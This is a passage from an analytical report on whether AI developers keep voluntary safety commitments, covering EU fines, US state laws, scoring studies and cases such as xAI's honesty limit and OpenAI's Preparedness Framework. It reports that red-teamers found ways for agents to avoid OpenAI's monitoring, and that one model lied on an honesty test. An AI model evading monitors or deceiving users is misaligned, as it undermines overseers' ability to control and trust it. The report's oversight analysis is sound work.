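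The office probably has enough staff to pursue one or two major cases, but it is much less clear whether it could also check the other companies closely at the same time. A signatory that stays out of the news may therefore face little more than a review of its paperwork.

### How likely must a fine be?

Consider a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, which makes its maximum fine €1.5 billion. It could earn an extra €300 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised. If the fine is the only thing it fears, it has reason to wait only when

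*p* × €1.5 billion ≥ €300 million,

where *p* is the chance of the maximum fine. The company must therefore expect at least a 20% chance.

That chance is the product of several others. Suppose the AI Office has a 50% chance of discovering the missing tests, a 60% chance of then pursuing the case, and a 70% chance of then proving a breach of the Act and not merely of the Code. The overall chance is 21%, just enough to deter the company. If the chance of discovery fell to 40%, the overall chance would drop to about 17% and the company would gain by releasing early.

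Assuming the maximum fine is also optimistic, because a fine must be proportionate to the breach. If the company expects a smaller fine, deterring it requires a higher chance of punishment.

| Fine the company expects if caught | Share of the maximum | Chance needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| €1.5 billion | 100% | 20% |
| €750 million | 50% | 40% |
| €500 million | 33% | 60% |
| €300 million | 20% | 100% |

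A fine below €300 million would not be enough to deter a violation, even if punishment were certain. Fines that low are quite possible. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. By Christoph's estimate, 3% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, exceeds €9 billion, so 10% would exceed €30 billion. Google's fine was therefore less than 3% of the maximum. The same share of €1.5 billion would be under €45 million, far less than the €300 million gain. One case under another law is not enough to predict how the Commission will use Article 101, but it is a good reason not to treat the ceiling as the likely fine.

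This calculation leaves out other losses, the largest of which may be from withdrawal from the market. If the company thought there was a 5% chance that the Commission would withdraw its model, costing it €2 billion in sales, the expected loss would be €100 million. The expected fine would then need to cover only the other €200 million, so a 13% chance of the maximum fine would be enough. A company with many European business customers might fear withdrawal more than any fine.

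Breaking a promise can also damage a company's reputation. A bank or hospital may cancel its contract after a formal finding that the company skipped safety tests, and staff may leave. These losses could begin as soon as the breach became public, long before the Commission decided on a fine.

Other omitted factors weaken the deterrent. The company earns its €300 million immediately but might pay the fine years later, after appeals. An early release could also bring a lasting lead over rivals, worth more than the first year's sales. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is a flat €15 million, which a start-up with little revenue and billions from investors could treat as an ordinary business expense.

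### American state laws

The same promises can have more legal force in the United States, where several states now regulate the largest developers directly. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and to comply with it. Ignoring the framework is therefore itself a violation, unlike under the AI Act. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

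SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A company can still rewrite the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, add to these duties from the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act*, by The Paypers (2026), describes the New York rules, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), covers the Illinois law.

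| Law | Takes effect | What it adds for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A published framework, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A published framework, incident reports within 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, beginning in 2028 |

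The fines are too small to deter the company in the example, which stands to gain several hundred times as much from an early release. The laws are more useful for discovering broken promises. An annual audit could reveal a skipped test that no employee or customer had reported, and Illinois is the first state to require such audits. A company that withdraws from the EU's Code must still follow these laws.

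### Promises as advertising

Consumer protection law can also apply to voluntary pledges. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misled consumers about something that mattered to them, even if the company's promise was not legally binding.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The inquiry has not established that either company deceived anyone.

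Laws against deception work best on specific statements of fact. If a company says that outside experts tested a model before release when they did not, investigators can prove the statement false. Proving that a company lied when it promised to "prioritise" research, or that it never meant to keep a promise it later dropped, is much harder. These laws may therefore give companies a reason to make vaguer promises, which would leave the public with less to check.

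The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order, often through a settlement, that requires the company to change its conduct, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. The promise gains real force only after an investigation, as with a binding commitment under Article 93.

### Whistleblowers and business customers

All these authorities need tips about where to look, and a company's own staff are well placed to provide them. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool for staff and promises to keep their reports confidential, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

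Businesses that build products on another company's model can use a separate channel to complain to the AI Office that the provider has broken the Act, for example by giving them inadequate documentation. A third channel covers AI systems that the office supervises directly. Two of the three require complainants to give their names, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out. A small business may hesitate to accuse the supplier its product depends on.

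Employees who report a breach risk more. Many of those who could do so at OpenAI or Anthropic work in the United States, so their protection depends largely on American law. In California, where both companies have their headquarters, SB 53 gives them stronger protection than the Code does.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave outside evaluators a more regular place inside the company. Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

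OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its embedded assessments. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). But OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Access of this kind can expose problems that no Model Report would contain. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when their work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to those runs for its most capable models. An official reading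 OpenAI's safety framework would have been unlikely to discover that the runs were unmonitored.

The limits on publication matter most when a finding is embarrassing. A redaction can protect a trade secret or remove instructions that would help an attacker, but readers cannot see the redacted text to judge whether removing it was justified. A delay of a few weeks could hold back bad news until after a launch. A company that agrees the scope of an evaluation with the evaluators can influence which questions they examine. METR's arrangement with Anthropic appears stronger on these points than OpenAI's agreements, since Anthropic can make only narrow redactions and its evaluators have broad access.

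These evaluators cannot punish anyone, and the arrangements are voluntary, but their findings could give the AI Office grounds to investigate. The Commission would find it harder to appoint the same people to carry out an official evaluation, because it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. The experts who know Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems best may therefore be among the hardest to appoint.

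## Scoring the promises against published documents

Most people who rely on these promises cannot question a company or test its models as the AI Office can, so they have to rely on what the company publishes. Through published documents, the average company has shown that it kept about half of its promises to the White House. Of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments, 12 have published the safety framework they promised.

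### From eight promises to 30 questions

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that made the White House commitments. They turned 30 phrases from the text into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company offers bounties for finding flaws. A company scored 1 on a question if its own documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it did what the phrase described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored press reports and leaks, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

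Two researchers scored every question separately and backed each score with a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The vague wording of the promises was one of the main causes of disagreement. If two researchers looking for the same evidence disagree on almost a quarter of the answers, a company accused of breaking one of these promises will often have a plausible defence.

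OpenAI had the highest score, and its result shows how the arithmetic works:

| Promise | Questions | OpenAI met | What its documents did not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models | 3 | 3 | |
| 2. Share information on risks | 4 | 4 | |
| 3. Protect model weights | 3 | 2 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| 4. Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 2 | |
| 5. Mark AI-generated content | 4 | 4 | |
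| 6. Publish reports on models | 7 | 5 | Limitations and suitable uses |
| 7. Research societal risks | 4 | 3 | A trust and safety team with enough resources or authority |
| 8. Help with society's challenges | 3 | 2 | Help for citizens to understand AI |
| Total | 30 | 25 | |

OpenAI scores 25 out of 30, or 83%. Every question counts equally, so the promise to publish reports has more than three times the weight of the promise to reward outsiders. If each promise counted equally instead, OpenAI would score 85%. The difference is small here, but counting questions equally would inflate the score of a company that wrote good reports and neglected its other promises.

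The companies averaged about 53%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, or four of 30 questions, but it had made the commitments only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that committed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Some of the later companies develop few models of their own, so they had little to report on subjects such as protecting model weights.

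### What a zero means

A company that scores zero on a promise has not shown that it kept the promise, though it may have done so. Only the sixth promise requires companies to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues score silence as zero on every promise because the companies made these promises in public and say they support transparency.

The alternatives would be worse. Giving credit for undocumented work would reward companies for publishing nothing. Leaving unanswered questions out of the total would allow a company to score 100% by documenting success on 10 questions and saying nothing about the other 20.

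A score of zero is stronger evidence of inaction on some promises than on others. A bounty programme has to be public so that outsiders can take part. Eight companies scored zero on that promise, which is good evidence that they had no such programme for AI models. A zero on protecting model weights is weaker evidence that a company did nothing, because publishing a detailed account of its defences could help a thief.

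Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits its results for individual companies.) The need for secrecy probably does not explain all of the low scores, because at least one company found something it could safely publish on each of the three questions about weights. OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls, and Anthropic disclosed an insider-risk programme.

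Scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them made no models that produce either. The four questions about this are worth 13 percentage points, as much as Apple's entire score. Every company also got a point for describing what its models can do, which also serves as marketing, and another for belonging to a consortium run by the US government. A company that made only text models therefore started with six points out of 30. Without the promise on marking content, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%.

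The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The 53% figure could therefore overstate or understate how far companies kept their word, and it covers only the period up to the end of 2024.

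The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. Partly for that reason, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each promise six months after making it.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework needs much less interpretation. METR has kept a list of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, since the commitments began to take effect. An early 2025 version lists 11 of the 20 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI had published only a draft, so about half the companies met the February 2025 deadline in full.

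Nvidia had published its framework by March 2025, when METR (2025) counted 12 companies that had done so. The count was still 12 in December. Six companies had published nothing that METR could list: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR puts IBM and Samsung in a separate group. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document is the framework promised at Seoul, which was to focus on severe risks.

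Two of the six companies with missing frameworks, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had not published one in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers nine companies, but none of the other four with missing frameworks. Unless one of those four has published a framework since December, ten of the 16 companies that made the promise in May 2024 have kept this part of it, as have two of the four that joined later.

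A company that missed the deadline could argue that its models fall outside the narrow definition of frontier AI. That is a weak excuse because the company accepted the deadline, and especially because Cohere and Naver, which also trail the leading developers, published frameworks.

Three of the missing companies are Chinese, and Chinese developers have made separate promises at home. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a pledge that 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red-teaming. Chinese law also requires security assessments before some public services launch, but these deal mainly with content and security, not catastrophic harm. A Chinese company may therefore test more than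 its missing framework suggests, but outsiders still have no thresholds to hold it to, which the Seoul framework was meant to provide.

### Do the frameworks contain what companies promised?

A company could meet the deadline with a document that leaves out the hard parts. At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds and to halt both development and deployment if they could not keep risks below them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of the 12 frameworks contain each of these elements:

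| Element | Frameworks that contain it | Frameworks that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Twelve of the 20 companies published a framework, but only six of the frameworks contain all three and so cover the central promise. Those six are from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

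Even that may be generous, because METR records whether a condition exists, not how strong it is. The Future of Life Institute found that four of the six (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Some now make the decision depend partly on what competitors do, an exception the Seoul text does not contain. Axios interprets the index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

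### Grading the quality of the frameworks

For its index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave a panel of seven experts evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. The panel graded the companies on the American school scale, from A+ to F. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed.

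The index's indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management. SaferAI's own grading of December 2025 is older but covers all 12 companies with a framework. The grades and scores below are for frameworks only:

| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | SaferAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| G42 | Not graded | 24% |
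| Meta | C- | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Amazon | Not graded | 18% |
| Microsoft | Not graded | 18% |
| Nvidia | Not graded | 16% |
| xAI | D | 16% |
| Magic | Not graded | 11% |
| Naver | Not graded | 10% |
| Cohere | Not graded | 8% |
| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | D- each | No framework |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F each | No framework |

SaferAI's graders used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four groups, an average of 34%. The median company scored 18%.

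These percentages measure company frameworks against criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. SaferAI treats the criteria as something to aim for. A framework could satisfy every Seoul commitment and still score poorly, so the percentages do not measure how much of the Seoul promise a company kept.

A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already do. SaferAI calculated that a company matching the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. The gap is largest in governance, where the best existing practices together would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Banks have long had risk committees and internal audits, so AI companies could adopt either right away. In risk analysis, the best practices together reach only 39%, so companies may lack good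 methods as well as the will to use them.

G42's third-place ranking calls for some caution, because SaferAI had helped write its framework. A company further from the technical frontier may also find it easier to publish ambitious rules, since it is less likely to have to apply them soon.

The two gradings differ slightly on Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI looked only at the wording of each framework, and Meta's contains more explicit scenarios of how harm could happen. The Future of Life Institute's panel could set its own weights for the indicators. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so an outsider cannot trace a C to particular sentences. SaferAI published its reasons for every score, as Wang and colleagues did.

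The newer index is the better guide to mid-2026 for the five companies whose frameworks appear in both gradings. SaferAI graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026. The December scores are more useful as a baseline and for the companies the index leaves out.

The index is also harder to use for judging the value of a signature because a company may get a slightly better grade simply for signing. Companies without a framework received some credit in this area for having signed safety commitments, and signing the EU's Code and signing the Seoul commitments are both indicators in another area. One of the experts dismissed such signatures as "generic and used only as a reference".

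### Wording that is hard to break

SaferAI's graders gave lower marks when a company wrote that it "may" do something instead of that it "will". This affects whether anyone can catch the company breaking a commitment. A company that writes that it will have outside experts test its safeguards is in breach if it launches one model without them, while a company that writes that it may do so can launch every model without them and still comply with its framework.

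Thresholds are often vague too. In the frameworks METR compared, Anthropic's threshold for weapons was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training. OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and Microsoft used "meaningful uplift". None of these phrases includes a number. Suppose novices in a trial complete 20% of a set of laboratory tasks without the model and 30% with it. One company could call that increase meaningful and add safeguards, while another could call it minor and release the model.

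One advantage of OpenAI's wording is that it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, a company could compare each new model with the previous one and find only a small increase each time, even if the total increase over several years was large.

A controlled trial with people would be the most direct way to find out whether a model has reached such a threshold, but the Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run one for the flagship model it examined. The companies instead use other tests, such as questions for the model to answer, and judge from the results how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

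All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders could verify. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. That omission matters because independent findings could make up for a vague threshold by showing the public what the model can do.

Some frameworks also became weaker. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised theirs while SaferAI was grading them, and both replaced some firm commitments with optional ones without explaining why. A company may have a good reason for this, such as finding that a test was useless, or it may have kept a practice and only stopped describing it. But without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the company was correcting its framework or retreating from its commitments. Anthropic, by contrast, published a long explanation when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so readers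 could at least judge its reasons.

California's rule on explaining material changes should make unexplained revisions rarer, but a company can still publish a weaker framework with a well-written excuse.

### What signatories have published under the Code

The Code adds little to this public record because its duty to publish is conditional. Outsiders can still compare a signatory's public framework with what the Code requires. METR's report makes this easier by setting extracts from the frameworks beside the Code's wording. METR lists published frameworks from seven of the companies that signed the safety and security chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

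| What the Code requires | Where | Signatories whose public framework lacked it in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers based on capabilities | Measure 4.1 | Cohere |
| Not releasing a model if its risks are unacceptable | Measure 4.2 | Cohere |
| Not continuing development if its risks are unacceptable | Measure 4.2 | Amazon, Cohere, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | Appendix 3 | Cohere, xAI |
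| Set times for testing | Measure 1.2 | Cohere, xAI |

A gap in this table does not prove that a company broke the Code. The company may have sent the AI Office a fuller document, and the grace period still had eight months left in December 2025. The safety chapter also binds only companies that have a model with systemic risk, and Cohere may not have one. xAI's gaps are harder to excuse because its largest models are almost certainly above the Act's computing threshold. Anyone relying on xAI's signature could reasonably ask the company whether the AI Office has a more complete version and, if so, why it isn't public.

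Mistral shows even more clearly how the two promises differ. It signed the whole Code, but the Future of Life Institute found no published framework. Mistral is therefore well over a year late under the Seoul commitments. It may still have complied with the Code, because it could have sent the AI Office a complete framework and decided that no public summary was necessary.

Some companies now have two public safety documents, which complicates scoring. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. According to the website TensorFeed, OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, when it added a Frontier Governance Framework to its Preparedness Framework.

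This division could help outsiders if the legal document contained the company's firm commitments and the voluntary one contained its further ambitions. But it could also let a company keep its most demanding promises in the voluntary document, which is easier to change. SaferAI graded Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than the compliance framework, so the 34% score applies to the document with less legal force.

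A reader should therefore check which document contains a promise before relying on it. If a threshold appears only in the voluntary policy, California's attorney general may have no power to enforce it. The AI Office may hold a version that differs from both documents, so the apparent strength of a public framework is only indirect evidence of how well a signatory follows the Code.

### When documents and practice differ

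An obvious objection to all these scores is that they measure what companies write, so a careful company that publishes little may score lower than a careless one with good writers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

Its own findings on whistleblowing contain examples of both errors. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, so a reader with only public documents would have rated it poorly. But Google described its rules in the institute's survey, and the rules it described scored 5.6 out of 10, almost level with Anthropic's 5.7. Meta's written rules scored 4.7, not far behind, but they looked much better than its treatment of an actual critic. The panel marked Meta down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising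 the company.

Surveys can fill some gaps, but companies choose whether to answer. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered before. Most of the companies with the lowest grades did not answer, so the survey added the least information about companies that already had the least public evidence.

A company can also score well and still have serious gaps. OpenAI ranked first in the White House study and second in SaferAI's grading, but outside researchers found in 2026 that it was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs.

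Scoring also risks penalising companies for candour. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute when its external tests took place relative to its internal use of a model. It disclosed that outside testers had finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess risks earlier. Companies that disclosed nothing avoided that criticism, although their practice may have been worse. Scoring silence as zero, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces this unfairness because a company then cannot gain by withholding an awkward answer.

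These errors do not affect every finding equally. If a company promised to publish a framework and has not, good practice inside the company does not fulfil the promise. The same is true if the framework contains no threshold, since the promise was meant to let outsiders know the threshold in advance. What a company does without publishing it matters much more for promises about testing, security and staff. For these, a low score is a reason to ask the company for evidence, and a high score shows only that it has described the right procedures.

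Independent audits could show whether a company follows those procedures. Anthropic's framework provides for outside reviews of both its compliance and its risk reports, which contributed to its higher grade. The Future of Life Institute found no audit mechanism in Google DeepMind's framework and recommended that Meta establish one.

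## Checking conduct when a promise becomes costly

What a company does when keeping a promise would delay a launch, help a rival or expose a failure shows more about its reliability than its documents do. Several companies faced this choice between March 2025 and November 2026. Most launched first and defended their interpretation of the promise afterwards, although Anthropic paid for one set of safeguards it had promised.

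### Why costly moments are informative

When a promise is easy to keep, reliable and unreliable companies both usually keep it, so an observer learns little from watching them. Suppose the observer thinks a company is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. When safety tests are easy to run, reliable companies finish them 98% of the time and unreliable ones 95%. If the company finishes its tests, the observer's estimate of the chance that it is reliable rises from 50% to only about 51%. When the tests would delay a launch, reliable companies finish them 80% of the time and unreliable ones 20%. In that case, finishing them raises the estimate from 50% to 80%, and skipping them lowers it to 20%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why one hard case can provide more evidence than years of easy ones.

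The public sees broken promises more often than kept ones. A company that holds back a model to finish its tests looks like any company with a late product, while a missing safety report soon attracts attention. Much of the evidence also comes from critics, especially the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. This evidence can show that a company broke a promise, but not how often companies keep promises that hurt them.

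### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

At Seoul, Google promised to assess its models' risks before release and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, play in those assessments. It had already promised the White House a public report on each significant new model.

On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free but published nothing about its safety tests. According to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the model card (a short safety report) that Google released on 16 April did not mention outside testing. A revised card on 28 April mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. In further technical reports up to June, Google still did not name them or say whether any government had taken part.

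That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The activist group PauseAI, which published their open letter, now lists 63 supporters for it. One of them, Lord Browne of Ladyton, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treat such commitments as optional (*Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025)).

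In April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was "experimental". The same month, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". PauseAI notes that Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had been involved.

The charge under Commitment VIII is much stronger than the one under Commitment I. Commitment I requires a company to assess a model before release but does not require it to publish the assessment by then, and PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the commitment's spirit. Google could have met Commitment VIII with one sentence, even one admitting that no government had tested the model, but it did not provide one when reporters asked. The "experimental" label is a poor excuse because anyone could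 use the model.

The Code did not yet exist, though Google later signed all of it. Under the Code, Google would have had to submit its full Model Report no later than 15 business days after release, whereas it published the public model card after 16. It would also have had to use outside testers or give a reason for not using them. But Google would have given this information to the AI Office, not to the parliamentarians.

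A similar dispute arose in February 2026, after Google had signed. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings. On 12 February, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had carried out further evaluations.

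A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model. If that is right, the public waited seven days for a safety report rather than 22. The AI Office may have received a Model Report on the first day, but the public still had to wait, even though Google had signed the Code.

### xAI's deadline and its 50% limit

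When the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks arrived in February 2025, xAI had only a draft. It set a new deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed that too (Çelebi, 2025). The final framework is dated 20 August (xAI, 2025). In the meantime, xAI released its flagship model, Grok 4, without a safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the company had promised at Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses.

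The August framework did contain a numerical limit, which is rare. According to Gallagher, it barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* also concludes from company documents that the release violated the policy.

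xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. There is something to this, since a programmer may care more about whether code works than whether the model is honest in conversation. But xAI had finished writing its framework only a week earlier and could have included an exemption for coding models. Gallagher adds that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, because such models often act on their own.

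This is one of the clearest breaches on record, but only because xAI had published a numerical limit. xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside that limit. The result could reflect real progress or training aimed at the test, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

xAI had signed the Code's safety and security chapter by the time it released the coding model. If the model posed systemic risk, xAI had to justify the release in a Model Report, where officials could have questioned its argument about coding. But the AI Office could not impose penalties for another year. At the end of 2025, xAI replaced the policy with a framework (xAI, 2025) written to comply with California's SB 53, under which a company breaks the law if it ignores its own framework.

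### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

The first prominent accusation under that law was against OpenAI. Its safety framework classifies models by how much harm they could enable, and a "High" rating for cybersecurity calls for safeguards against misalignment, which means the model acting deceptively, sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with that rating. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

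OpenAI answered that its framework was ambiguous. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and internal safety group had found no long-range autonomy in the model.

The critics rejected the explanation. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the rule did not look ambiguous. A commentary on the 2025 framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also describes cybersecurity as the category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

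OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its reading. But it adopted the lenient reading just when the strict one would have required more work. The lenient reading also depended on a fact about long-range autonomy that OpenAI could not firmly establish, since it acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones. It could have amended the framework first, as SB 53 allows.

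OpenAI had signed the whole Code, so its Model Report would have had to explain why the risk was acceptable without the disputed safeguards. The AI Office could have challenged that reasoning only informally, because its enforcement powers would not take effect for another six months. In California, the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

### Promises that depend on rivals

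A company can also write an exception into its promise before keeping it becomes costly. Under the 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's.

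The last condition is weaker than it sounds. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 20%, OpenAI could drop to 40% and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk should prevent a cut that large, but OpenAI would assess that risk itself. It could argue that its model adds little danger because criminals can already use the rival's. If every developer reasoned this way, each could lower its safeguards in turn and claim that its own cut made little difference.

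Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected both to this clause and to a change that made testing for political disinformation voluntary. Another critic, quoted in *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* from the news aggregator Briefly, said that OpenAI had stopped requiring safety tests for fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular use) without including this in its list of changes.

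Using the clause could put OpenAI in conflict with the Seoul commitments, which have no exception for what rivals do, though adopting it did not in itself break a promise. Under the Code, which OpenAI signed later, the company would also have to justify the change and still judge the remaining risk acceptable.

Anthropic went further with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the first version, from 2023, the company accepted that it would have to "temporarily pause training" if its safety measures could not keep up with its models, as PC Gamer quotes it. Later versions described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, language that version 3.0 removed.

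Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for changing its policy. It often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and no company could achieve the strongest security without their help. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

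Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, gave another reason, which Gallagher quotes. He said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, the more a company would lose by finding its model dangerous, the less an outsider can trust a finding that it is safe.

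Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, give arguments for and against dropping the promise. Dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies. It also deprives governments of a powerful warning, because a pause would have shown them that Anthropic considered the danger serious. But the old promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to cases where a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

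Williams and Freund compare three choices Anthropic had: keep the promise and fall behind when it applied, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the third because a promise that a company will not keep misleads everyone who relies on it. This is a good argument for admitting that the old promise was unrealistic, but it also gives outsiders a reason to trust the next promise less. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its word.

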